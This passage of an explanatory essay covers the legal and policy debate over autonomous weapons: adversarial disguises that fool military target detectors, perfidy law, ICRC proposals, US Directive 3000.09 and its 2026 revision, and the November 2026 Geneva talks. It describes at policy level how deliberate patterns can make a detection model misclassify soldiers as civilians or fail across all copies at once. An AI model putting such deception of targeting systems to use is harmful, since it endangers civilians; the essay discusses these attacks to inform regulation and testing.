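The test may be hard to apply to the disguises that armies are most likely to use. In the laboratory, attacks meant to cause any error succeeded far more often than attacks meant to cause a specific one, and an opponent usually can't see the model's output. An army that covers a tank with netting may not know whether the detector will report nothing, an ambulance or a second tank. Investigators would also struggle to tell whether a deliberate pattern or the model's ordinary brittleness caused an error unless they had the weapon's model and sensor records. The glass box proposal could help if the records included the sensor data.

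Soldiers who pretend to be civilians or Red Cross staff to attack commit perfidy, which is unlawful. Kwik tentatively argues that a pattern that makes a weapon's model label soldiers as civilians is different, because the law forbids deceiving people and a machine only follows its programming. The case for calling it perfidy is stronger if a human operator cancels a strike because of the false label.

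### Prohibition, limits and permission

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ethical argument for a ban is that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. The technical argument is that tests can't establish how a weapon will behave against an opponent who is trying to fool it. Amoroso and colleagues note that an attack can abruptly make a predictable system unpredictable, so the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons might cover more systems than it first appears to.

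For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommends limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use, together with human supervision. These limits reduce the harm an error can do, whatever caused it. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles. On a road with 990 of them, it would flag about ten. In a stretch of sea that contains only warships, it would flag none, and no opponent could trick it into hitting a civilian vehicle. A short mission also leaves less time for conditions to change. The main drawback is that much fighting takes place in cities, where such limits would rule out many uses. But Amoroso and colleagues observe that few people object to defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets.

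Governments that would permit autonomous weapons after testing can reply that people also make mistakes. Soldiers in the Maven comparison misidentified some tanks, and human decisions led to the Kabul drone strike. If a weapon makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths. Retraining can also correct an error in every copy of a model at once, whereas soldiers have to learn individually.

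The comparison should cover whether mistakes are shared, as well as how common they are on average. Suppose 100 operators each mistake 4% of buses for military trucks, and 100 copies of one model each mistake 2%. In normal conditions, the model is safer. But every copy will tend to fail on the same buses, while the operators' mistakes will mostly involve different ones. An opponent who finds a pattern that makes one copy fail can use it against all 100. Kwik cites a Pentagon assessment that compares this to monoculture in farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop. Permission is therefore easiest to defend if the army can detect such a failure quickly, withdraw the model, and test the replacement before using it. More thorough testing makes the replacement slower, as the example of the 3,000 trials suggests.

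In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier AI was not yet reliable enough, but accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. His argument was about large general-purpose models, so it doesn't show how reliable a specialised tank detector could be.

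### US policy

US policy roughly amounts to permitting autonomous weapons after testing. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It sets guidelines for making failures less likely and less harmful. The Pentagon's director of operational testing must evaluate whether the weapons that office oversees have met rigorous standards in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". The rule therefore covers both accidental changes in conditions and deliberate attacks.

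The 2023 version of the directive added a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to coordinate them, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. An official told the outlet that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Outsiders can't easily judge how strictly the Pentagon applies it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little on the subject.

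On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. It also discusses treating the kill chain itself, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Under that definition, software like Maven might need the same approval as a missile.

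A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement. According to the Office of Senator Gallego, he also asked whether the Pentagon had assessed adversaries' attempts to cause or exploit autonomous weapon incidents to undermine US basing rights. An opponent with that aim would want the weapon to hit civilians, as in the example of the bags.

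The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. The deadline passed on 3 September, so a new text may since have replaced parts of the 2023 version. A yearly policy review could help the rules keep pace with technology, but each retrained model would still need testing. The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing for wider use. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo followed two months later.

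### The Geneva talks

International talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding its legal form. In September 2025, 42 countries said the group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

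The convention's members met in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The US preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

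*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed wording weakened overnight. An early proposal would have had states negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on the last day, it had become a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared.

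On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide whether it should be binding only after it is drafted. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, who supports a treaty, argues that states that want one will now have to pursue it outside the convention. That would free them from the Russian and US vetoes, but if those two countries stayed out, the treaty would not bind two of the armed forces most likely to use such weapons.
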